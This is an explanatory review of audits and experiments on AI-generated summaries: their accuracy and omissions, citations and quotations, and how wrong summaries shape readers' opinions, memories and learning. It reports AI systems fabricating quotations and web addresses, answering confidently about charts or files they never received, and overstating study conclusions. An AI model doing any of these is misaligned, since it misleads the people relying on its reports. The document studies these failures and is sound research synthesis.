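To find omissions, graders need to know beforehand what a good answer should contain. The health questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors had listed what each answer should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded Google's summaries against these lists. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than wrong statements.

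The completeness score is probably too harsh. The doctors wrote their lists for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than Google's summaries, and a missing item may not have been on the cited pages either. Still, it makes little difference to a patient whether the summary or its sources left out a warning sign.

The lists also show how much an error rate depends on what the grader looks for. In a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed. For some summaries, doctors had also named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test the blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these summaries, 22.2% made such a claim, including some that had passed the general check. The doctors didn't fully agree on these verdicts. In a sample of 3,000 gradings, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed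 with one another.

It would help to know how often people make the same mistakes. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations sometimes make errors of this kind, but its journalists rated no human-written answers for comparison. Agnoli and colleagues compared the quality of the pages in Google's summaries with that of its ordinary results, but didn't test what a person would learn from reading those results. Someone who skimmed five websites might easily miss the same warning sign.

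*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models, looking for conclusions that were broader than the original's. For example, a paper might report that a drug helped the patients in one trial, while the summary says that the drug helps patients. The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human writers. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now out of date, so the size of the gap applies to older models. The type of error still matters because a claim-by-claim check can miss it. In the drug example, the paper does mention the drug, the patients and the benefit.

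### Documents the system never read

Sometimes a language model never receives the document it is asked to summarize, because an upload fails or a link leads to a login page. It can still write something plausible from the file name, the question and its general knowledge. If the tenant's lease failed to load, four sentences about a typical lease might look just like a summary of the real one.

In 2025 OpenAI tested for this by asking models about charts from scientific papers after removing the charts. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released that August, did so 9% of the time. Both models are old, and a missing chart isn't quite the same as a missing contract, but the drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. These rates apply only when something is missing, so if one upload in a hundred failed, a 9% rate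 would produce an invented answer about once in 1,100 uploads. The user would have no way to tell from the prose which answer was invented.

AI systems also attribute claims and quotations to real sources that don't contain them. In the EBU study, Gemini credited Radio France for an answer about Elon Musk but linked to a video from Britain's Telegraph newspaper that contained none of the information. When asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity gave quotations attributed to a trade union and the city council that the BBC couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In those answers, a quotation was poor evidence that the system had read the page, though readers may take it as good evidence.

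### Citations in research agents' reports

Research agents can also cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. It also notes that the usual tests check whether a cited page supports the claim, but not whether the page exists. This can make agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 10% of a report's links are invented and a test leaves them out. If the remaining pages support 90% of their claims, the test gives a score of 90%, although only 81% of all the cited claims have support.

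Working links don't guarantee that the sources support a report's claims. Support rates were low in the test by Onweller and colleagues, and they fell further when the models searched more. So a report with sixty links isn't necessarily better supported than one with ten, and its links take much longer to check.

Audits of agents also differ in what they treat as the source. Onweller and colleagues used the web pages themselves, whereas Hirsch and colleagues compared each component's sentences only with what that component had received. Under Hirsch and colleagues' method, if one component misreads a web page and the component writing the report repeats its note faithfully, the repeated sentence counts as correct. This avoids attributing the first component's error to the second, but the person reading the report still gets the wrong fact.

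It is hard to say whether agents' citations improved in 2026. On DRBench, a 2025 test with 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test built from tasks people had given to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower score on DRACO doesn't show that citations got worse.

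Oumi ran the closest thing to a repeated test, although it covered Google's summaries and not agents' reports. Oumi ran its questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The newer summaries were right more often. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links point to, so a change in which passages Google links to could explain some of the rise. Even so, someone who clicked through to confirm a correct answer would have failed to find full support more often in February than in October.

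## Experiments on accepting wrong answers and deciding to check

A wrong summary does most of its harm when the reader doesn't notice the error. To find out how often people notice, researchers usually build a chatbot that deliberately gives wrong answers to some participants, chosen at random, and right answers to the rest.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total and hypotheses registered beforehand. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

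Most participants had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments, including puzzles on which they could have used the chatbot but didn't.

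| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their average accuracy was only about 51%, because about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Access raised confidence by almost 12 points but accuracy by only between 5 and 6. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

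The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people consult the chatbot more, or follow its wrong answers more often. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit seems to have mainly hurt people who rejected a wrong answer. More than two-thirds of them still got the puzzle wrong, though some may have run out of time.

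In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery with each right answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce uncritical reliance but don't eliminate it.

But the table suggests that the rewards and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles without making them much more resistant to wrong answers. People who received rewards and feedback also did much better without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered their score by 18.7 points from that higher baseline, compared with 11.7 points for the others. The two losses are almost identical as a share of the puzzles each group would otherwise have solved, at 29% and 28%. The baselines are rough because each person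 solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave also tested rewards and feedback only together. That matters because people learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, and someone who reads a summary of a lease gets no such feedback.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it replace their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator.

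Their experiments did not measure scrutiny, though. When participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they gave that answer as their own 73.2% of the time across the three experiments. Every such case counted as surrender, even if the participant had worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already thought of 10 cents before opening the chat. The second possibility is a serious problem, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, since it leaves out the mistakes people would have made anyway.

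Following the chatbot can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and participants had good reason to expect right answers because ordinary chatbots solve puzzles like these easily. If people kept behaving as they did in the first experiment, they would do better with a chatbot than without one as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% on their own.

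These results are also hard to apply to documents. People have to solve a puzzle to check its answer, and some can't, whereas a tenant mainly needs patience to check whether a lease contains a fee. The wrong answer to a puzzle feels right, but a false statement about a fee may not. Both differences suggest that people would catch more errors in a summary than in a puzzle answer if they looked at the source. But checking a forty-page document takes much longer than checking a three-line puzzle, and these experiments can't show how many people would do it.

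People who said they trusted AI were the most likely to accept wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

### Facts that people could look up

Participants in the puzzle experiments had little besides their own reasoning to check the chatbot against. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could also use the web. They answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, with working links. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could click a button to open Google's search results, or use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

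Participants still depended heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the right answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Whether people checked was mostly a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people visited at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. Many participants wrote afterwards that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the browser records show that they were no more likely to visit a website when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is probably the experiment's most worrying result, because it suggests that people's sense of which answers needed checking was close to useless, at least for these questions.

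People who trusted chatbots less, or who thought the question was hard for a chatbot, were much more likely to visit ordinary websites. People who trusted chatbots more tended to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak check. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a cause of these choices, but they measured it at the end of the experiment. Someone who had looked up three answers and found them wrong would naturally report less trust, so checking may have caused some of the distrust. The difficulty ratings have the same problem, because people gave them after answering each question.

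People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people were better at judging what they found.

Participants who visited more AI sources, meaning other chatbots or AI search summaries, gave more right answers overall, but visits to ordinary websites made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that AI tools combine sources efficiently, while people who searched for themselves often stopped at the first website that agreed with the chatbot. They recommend checking answers with a second AI tool.

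Their data give this advice little support. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they used more of them than usual. People who are good at this kind of task may simply tend to use more AI sources. Using AI sources also predicted accuracy only when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, neither AI sources nor ordinary websites clearly helped.

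A simpler explanation for the failure of web search is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil, and Wikipedia's list also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, the right answer. Even a careful searcher could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake. A tenant who checks a summary against her lease doesn't have this problem, because the lease settles what she agreed to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about checking one web page against another than about checking a summary against its source.

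### Warmth, fluency and citations

People who can't tell which answers need checking may judge an answer by how it sounds or looks. Yazan and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a warmer chatbot, which presented the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

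This evidence is fragile. The warm tone raised agreement by a similar amount when the chatbot was right, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the result for all answers combined. If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people agree more whether or not the answer is right. The warm tone did not clearly change how often participants checked or how accurate they were. Only seven participants mentioned the tone, and four of them judged the chatbot negatively because of it.

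The evidence on fluent and confident prose is less direct. Shaw and Nave had their chatbot present its wrong answers confidently, but they didn't compare it with a hesitant one, so their results don't show whether the tone mattered. Yazan and colleagues describe earlier experiments that bear on the question. In one, people found information more credible and were worse at spotting inaccuracies when they read it in a conversation rather than in static text like a Wikipedia article. In another, people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when they did badly, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable", which is a poor test of text from a language model.

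Citations should be more useful than tone because people can follow them, but they can also raise trust merely by being there. For the largest experiment on this, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults in spring 2024 and showed them Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The wording was the same for everyone, but only some participants saw links to sources. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

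Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even allowing generously for chance, the loss was at most about 0.05 points, roughly half the gain from having links. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but didn't seem to notice a bad link there either.

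Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that one bad link in an answer does little to reduce trust. It also measured ratings, not whether people accepted something false, since the text never changed. Two of Google's nine answers contained errors. One, about fighting inflation, included measures against deflation and cited an article on deflation. The researchers left both answers out of the comparison between good and bad links because neither had a fully valid version.

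A smaller experiment found that people do trust answers less when all the citations are irrelevant than when they are relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and added zero, one or five citations to the answers. For some participants, the citations came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. A link about an unrelated subject is easier to notice than a single broken link, which may explain why the results of the two experiments differ.

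Participants mostly trusted the answers without looking at the sources. Ding and colleagues counted even moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check, yet participants did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. So a bad citation may add to trust only until someone looks at it. However, there were few such cases, and the people who looked may have already been suspicious.

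In the tests of warmth and links, the facts in the answer stayed the same, so the extra agreement or trust came from presentation alone. Trials of remedies can test whether an interface's presentation could instead draw people's attention to the evidence.

### Rejecting right answers

People also reject AI answers that are right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who had consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its right answers. In the second, the figure was about 20%, even without a time limit, and 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never.

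With unlimited time, people who ignored the chatbot solved 51.5% of the puzzles, while people who used it more often averaged about 50%, because its wrong answers hurt their scores as much as its right ones helped. With a more reliable chatbot, ignoring it would have lowered people's scores considerably, since the frequent users solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its right answers, which is a form of under-reliance. They also classify people as under-reliant if they checked websites for every question and preferred what they found there, which seems too harsh. People can check an answer without rejecting it, and checking is sensible when half of the answers are wrong. One participant they cite as an example of under-reliance wrote that the chatbot's answers were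 mostly wrong, which was a slight exaggeration. An earlier study they describe gives stronger evidence of under-reliance. In it, some people hesitated to accept predictions from models that were substantially more accurate than humans, even when the models gave explanations.

An AI label alone can make people more cautious. Li and Aral presented the same text to some participants as an ordinary search result and told them that no AI had written it. These participants were 0.14 points out of 7 more willing to share it with a friend. They also trusted it slightly more, but that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test.

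### Short tasks for small payments

These experiments show that a wrong answer from an AI can make people less accurate than they would have been alone, and that people may rely on that answer even when they can easily use a search engine. They provide much weaker evidence of how often this happens outside an experiment.

One reason is the error rate. The chatbots in the puzzle and fact experiments were wrong about half the time, while the largest audit of Google's summaries found that 11% of claims lacked support. People who see frequent errors have many chances to become suspicious. In the older flight simulations, people monitored automation less well when its performance never varied. Readers of mostly accurate summaries may therefore miss a larger share of the errors, although they will encounter fewer.

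The payments also make it hard to say whether people were careless. In the experiment with factual questions, participants earned £12.50 an hour and a bonus of at most 10p per right answer. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so a check that always found the truth would have earned at most 5p on average, the pay for about 14 seconds of work. By the formula for when a check is worthwhile, most of these were not. Many participants still checked, perhaps because they like to be right, or because the researchers had given them a search button and were recording their browsing. A tenant reading about her own lease has far more reason to check, but no researcher is recording whether she does.

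Yazan and colleagues report that most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install a browser extension, so those who stayed may have been more comfortable with technology than average. Participants also asked the chatbot fewer questions as the session went on, probably because they were tired, so this decline doesn't show how long-term users behave.

The experiments also tested only one kind of mistake. Every deliberately wrong answer stated something false, and nobody received a summary that left out something important.

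## Experiments on how summaries change opinion, memory and knowledge

A summary can influence people even if everything in it is true. It may describe a medicine's harms in detail and its benefits only briefly, or be the first thing they read on the subject. It also saves them the work of piecing the facts together, work they may learn a good deal from.

### Opinions on debated health issues

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search results pages on four debated health issues to 2,004 people. (This is not the team that audited Google's summaries.) Some pages had no AI summary. The rest had one that emphasised either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, their intentions, and their support for related public policies.

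Attitudes moved towards the side the summary took. People who read about benefits were about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms were less favourable by about the same amount. If one person were picked at random from the benefits group and one from the group without a summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure rises to about 64% if the second person comes from the harms group instead.

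Summaries about harms also reduced people's intentions and policy support, while summaries about benefits didn't clearly raise either. But when the researchers compared the two kinds of summary directly, they found no reliable difference, so the apparently stronger effect of summaries about harms could be due to chance.

A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Participants who generally trusted AI shifted more on several measures. Participants who knew little about an issue were easier to persuade of its benefits, but not of its harms.

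A fair summary should influence someone who knows nothing about the issue. But opposite summaries of the same issue pushed people in opposite directions, and a reader outside an experiment usually sees only one. That reader's opinion then depends partly on which points the system happened to select, or on which points an outsider managed to get into the summary.

Summaries can also improve a discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media, in which people wrote better comments when they had AI summaries but took part less.

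### Reading the summary before the evidence

On a search page, people can look at the summary and the ordinary results in any order. *First Impressions* (2026), by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, controlled the order in a study of Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. The 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

Participants evaluated each product in three stages. They first saw the seller's title, picture and description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, each on a five-point scale. The change in ratings from one stage to the next measures how much the latest source changed their opinion.

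The researchers also varied whether each source was positive or negative. They reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summary of the product by hand, for example changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow. They used real reviews, either four favourable or four unfavourable.

Participants moved towards the summary's verdict by an average of 0.64 points, but the size of the shift varied widely. The table shows the shifts in attitude that the researchers' statistical model predicts for someone with an average initial rating.

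| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Positive summaries may have had a weak effect because ratings had little room to rise. Participants had just read the seller's own description, so many of them probably liked the product already. Someone who gives a product four out of five can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three.

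Wang and colleagues explain the effect of order by *anchoring*, the tendency to lean too heavily on the first information one receives. People form an opinion from what they read first, then judge later information against it. Some of the effect may not be a bias, because a summary adds much more to what people know when they have seen only an advertisement than when they have just read four reviews.

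Anchoring alone can't explain the results, though, because the reviews were about equally influential whether people read them first or second. Conflict between the two sources raised the influence of the reviews by 0.67 points and that of the summary by only 0.08, although Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would side with the summary. This difference must come from how people responded to the second source, since the first had nothing to conflict with when they read it. Participants who read a misleading summary first changed their minds when they reached the reviews, whereas those who started with the reviews often ignored a summary that contradicted them.

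One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The reviews also contained better evidence than the summaries. An unhappy customer wrote that the camera's shutter jammed during a photo shoot a year after purchase, while the negative summary reported only that the camera "doesn't work properly".

This is fairly good news for people who go on to read the reviews, as everyone in the experiment had to. But a shopper who stops at the summary never sees the evidence that could change her mind.

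Participants seemed unaware of how much the summaries affected them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, yet it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that warnings meant to make people more sceptical of AI may miss the problem, since these people were already sceptical. That is a reasonable worry, but helpfulness and influence are different things. A shopper could find the reviews more helpful because of their detail, even if the summary had already put her off the product. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

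Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries in this experiment were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are. Participants also chose for an imaginary friend and spent no money. The size of the shifts may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary shopping, though the difference between the two orders is harder to dismiss.

### Summaries that changed a review's tone

In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, computer scientists tested language models' summaries of product reviews. The models changed the reviews' sentiment in 26.5% of cases, partly by leaving out nuances that came late in the text. For example, if a customer praises a headlamp for three sentences and then mentions that it broke, the summary may keep only the praise.

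The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. The university says the summaries made customers "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%.

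With so few people, the estimate is rough. If half had read the summaries and half the reviews, and each had made a single decision, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 52 points. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment shows what can happen when a summary gets the tone badly wrong but is little guide to the effect of a typical one. Even if all the summaries that changed a review's sentiment raised purchases by 31 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be only about 8 points. Some summaries presumably made a review more negative, which would lower the average further.

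The models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, so current systems may change the tone less often.

### Witnesses who read a wrong account

Someone who attended an event seems much better placed than a shopper to notice mistakes in a summary, because she can compare it with what she remembers. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They first measured how well AI systems summarise a video, then whether a wrong summary changes people's memory of it.

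The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. One clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, which tells drivers to give way. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each summary had seven to 21 mistakes and that, on average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Some added pedestrians or vehicles that weren't in the clip. The instructions set a minimum of 300 words, which is a lot for a 25-second video and may have encouraged padding, but that can't explain why the collision was missing. The test used only two similar clips and one set of instructions, so the results may not apply to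 video summaries in general, and newer models may do better.

In the second half of the study, 328 people watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, and then took a recognition test with 12 two-choice questions. Of those whose summary was accurate about the sign, 83.6% remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. Across all participants, 96.6% remembered whether it was day or night, so they hadn't forgotten the whole video.

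The researchers had inserted the errors themselves by replacing the passages on details that differed between the clips with AI-written text from other summaries, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, or the reverse. The experiment therefore tested the effect of one plausible false detail. It didn't test whether people would forget the collision if the summary left it out, which seems much less likely.

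Everyone read a summary, so the gap of almost 39 points combines the harm from a wrong summary with the help from a right one. A simple model can separate them. Suppose that a share *s* of people take the sign from the summary, right or wrong, and that the others rely on their memory, which is right with probability *m*. Then:

s + (1 − s) · m = 0.836 for the accurate summary

(1 − s) · m = 0.448 for the misleading summary

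Subtracting the second line from the first gives *s* = 0.388, so *m* is about 0.73. On these assumptions, about four in ten people followed the summary. An accurate summary raised the share of correct answers from an estimated 73% to 84%, and a misleading one lowered it to 45%. Real memory is more complicated than this model, and checking the estimate would require a group that read no summary. Still, the model suggests that accurate summaries can help people remember, though misleading ones hurt more than accurate ones helped.

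It is less certain that the summary changed what people remembered. Some may have vaguely remembered a stop sign but trusted the written account more. The test can't distinguish these people from those who now pictured a yield sign. Researchers could find out by offering a choice between the true sign and a third sign the summary never mentioned. People who had only deferred to the summary should still choose correctly, while those who had lost the original memory would have to guess.

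The result fits a long line of research, including experiments from 1978 described by SmarterArticles. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then misled some of them about whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. The misleading information distorted memories more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it right after the slides. Sim and colleagues also gave people the summary shortly before the test, a day or two after the video, so their result may be close to the worst case. A summary that arrives minutes after a meeting might distort people's memories less.

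### Why a witness is a poor check

Police officers in several American states file reports that software drafted from their body-camera audio. The usual safeguard is that the officer, who was at the scene, reads and corrects the draft.

This safeguard works only if the officer's memory is independent of the draft, and reading the draft can change what he remembers. An officer who saw a stop sign may read about a yield sign in the draft, come to remember a yield sign, and approve the error after an honest check. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, his *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, would then be lower than his original memory would suggest. Reading the draft doesn't change the recording, so he can check the draft against that, as a tenant can check a summary against the lease.

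Participants accepted the false sign equally often whether Sim and colleagues told them that an AI system or a person had written the summary, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). How much they trusted AI and how familiar they were with it made no difference either. In the search experiment, by contrast, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. One possible reason for the difference is that people can decide to discount an opinion but may not notice where a remembered detail came from.

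Being confident about what they saw may not make people warier of an AI's account either. In Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall*, people watched a short robbery video and wrote a witness statement with the help of a GPT model. Among those using the ordinary version of the model, people who thought they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote.

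A second team found a similar effect on memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in the AI text distorted people's memory of the incident and their view of it. Actively reviewing the report only partly protected them. Participants read about the incident instead of seeing it, so the study is closer to reading a document and later a bad summary of it.

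By contrast, an earlier experiment at the MIT Media Lab found no clear effect of misleading summaries on false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who discussed a text with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Those who read a misleading summary had only slightly more than people who read an honest one or none, and the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as Sim and colleagues found. The two studies used different material and tests, so the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the detail in question.

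Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT researchers, said in the Deccan Herald article *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* that, besides forming false memories, people who got misleading summaries or chats retained less of the true information. He said they were also less confident about the true facts they did remember.

### Learning from a summary or from web pages

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) tested whether people learn less deeply from an AI summary even when the summary has no errors. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their seven experiments. The experiments had over 10,000 participants in total, according to *Research Summary*, a digest for educators.

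In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject using either ChatGPT or Google search, then wrote their advice. This comparison mixes several possible causes. For example, ChatGPT might have given people less information than the websites did, which alone would make their advice thinner.

The second experiment dealt with that problem by giving all 1,979 participants the same information. Each could type only one query and, whatever it was, received results the researchers had prepared. Some saw a series of linked websites, and others saw a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment kept the platform the same by comparing Google's ordinary results on how to live more healthily with its AI Overviews on the same topic.

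Across these experiments, people given summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice, and felt it was less their own. The advice was shorter and more similar across people. In later experiments, recipients were less likely to follow such advice, and the difference remained when the summaries included live web links.

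Melumad and Yun attribute this to a difference in effort. Someone with a list of websites has to open them, notice where they disagree, and combine them into an answer. They argue that this work produces deep knowledge, and that people who read a summary skip it. The second experiment supports this explanation. Both groups had the same information, so the difference in what they learned must come from how they received it.

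Something other than effort could still explain this result. Separate websites may present the same fact in several ways, which could help people remember it or give them more ideas to write about. To isolate effort, the researchers could give half the participants a summary and have the other half assemble the same summary from scattered notes. If the people who assembled it wrote richer advice, effort would be the better explanation.

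The experiments also measured knowledge indirectly, through participants' sense of how much they had learned and the advice they wrote. People can misjudge how much they learned, and someone who knows plenty may still write short advice to save effort, since participants earned the same payment however good their advice was. The later experiments included topics of high personal relevance and found the same pattern, which makes boredom a less likely explanation, but a factual test a week later would be more convincing.

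Xu, Dash and colleagues mention earlier research that seems to contradict these results, in which people recalled more and learned better from summarised texts than from full ones. The findings could both be right, because a good summary can help someone remember the main points of one text, while someone who has to advise a friend benefits from having compared several. Summary readers also spent less time, and Melumad and Yun's results don't show whether they learned less per minute. Shallow knowledge is enough for a tenant with one question about her lease, but a law student who reads only summaries of leases takes a greater risk, especially if the habit weakens her ability to read a full lease.

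### How often and how soon researchers measured these effects

The best-supported finding is that people's opinions shift towards a summary's verdict. Three separate teams found this in experiments on health issues and real products, with summaries made in different ways. Their results differ on whether negative summaries persuade more than positive ones. Reading order mattered much more in the Amazon experiment than the summary's position did on the search page, perhaps because people can read the search results first even when the summary is at the top.

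The evidence on memory is more limited. Two teams found that errors in AI text distort people's memory of an incident, and a third found no clear effect from summaries. The 44.8% figure comes from one question in one experiment. Evidence for shallower learning comes from many more people, but the same two researchers ran all seven experiments. Only the Amazon experiment tested whether people underestimate a summary's influence.

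The largest gap in this research is how long the effects last. Participants in the Amazon study gave their ratings right after reading, in a survey that took about ten minutes, and Melumad and Yun's participants learned about a topic and then wrote their advice. Sim and colleagues waited a day or two between the video and the summary, but gave the memory test directly after the summary. An opinion about a product such as a dog leash may fade within hours. But a witness who signed a statement containing a false detail, such as the wrong road sign, may reread it before a trial, and each reading could make that detail more familiar.

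## Records and surveys of how people use summaries in daily life

Participants in the experiments described so far knew that somebody would look at their answers. At home, usually nobody notices whether people open the source, and what people do often differs from what they say they do.

### Hiding the summaries from some users

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recorded two weeks of ordinary browsing by 1,065 people in the United States. All used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension the researchers had built. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The other 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

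In the first two groups, about 42% of searches triggered a summary, or would have without the extension. The table gives the results from the April draft. It counts clicks to other websites, but not clicks on adverts.

| | Summaries visible | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger a summary: clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that trigger a summary: share with no click | 72% | 54% |
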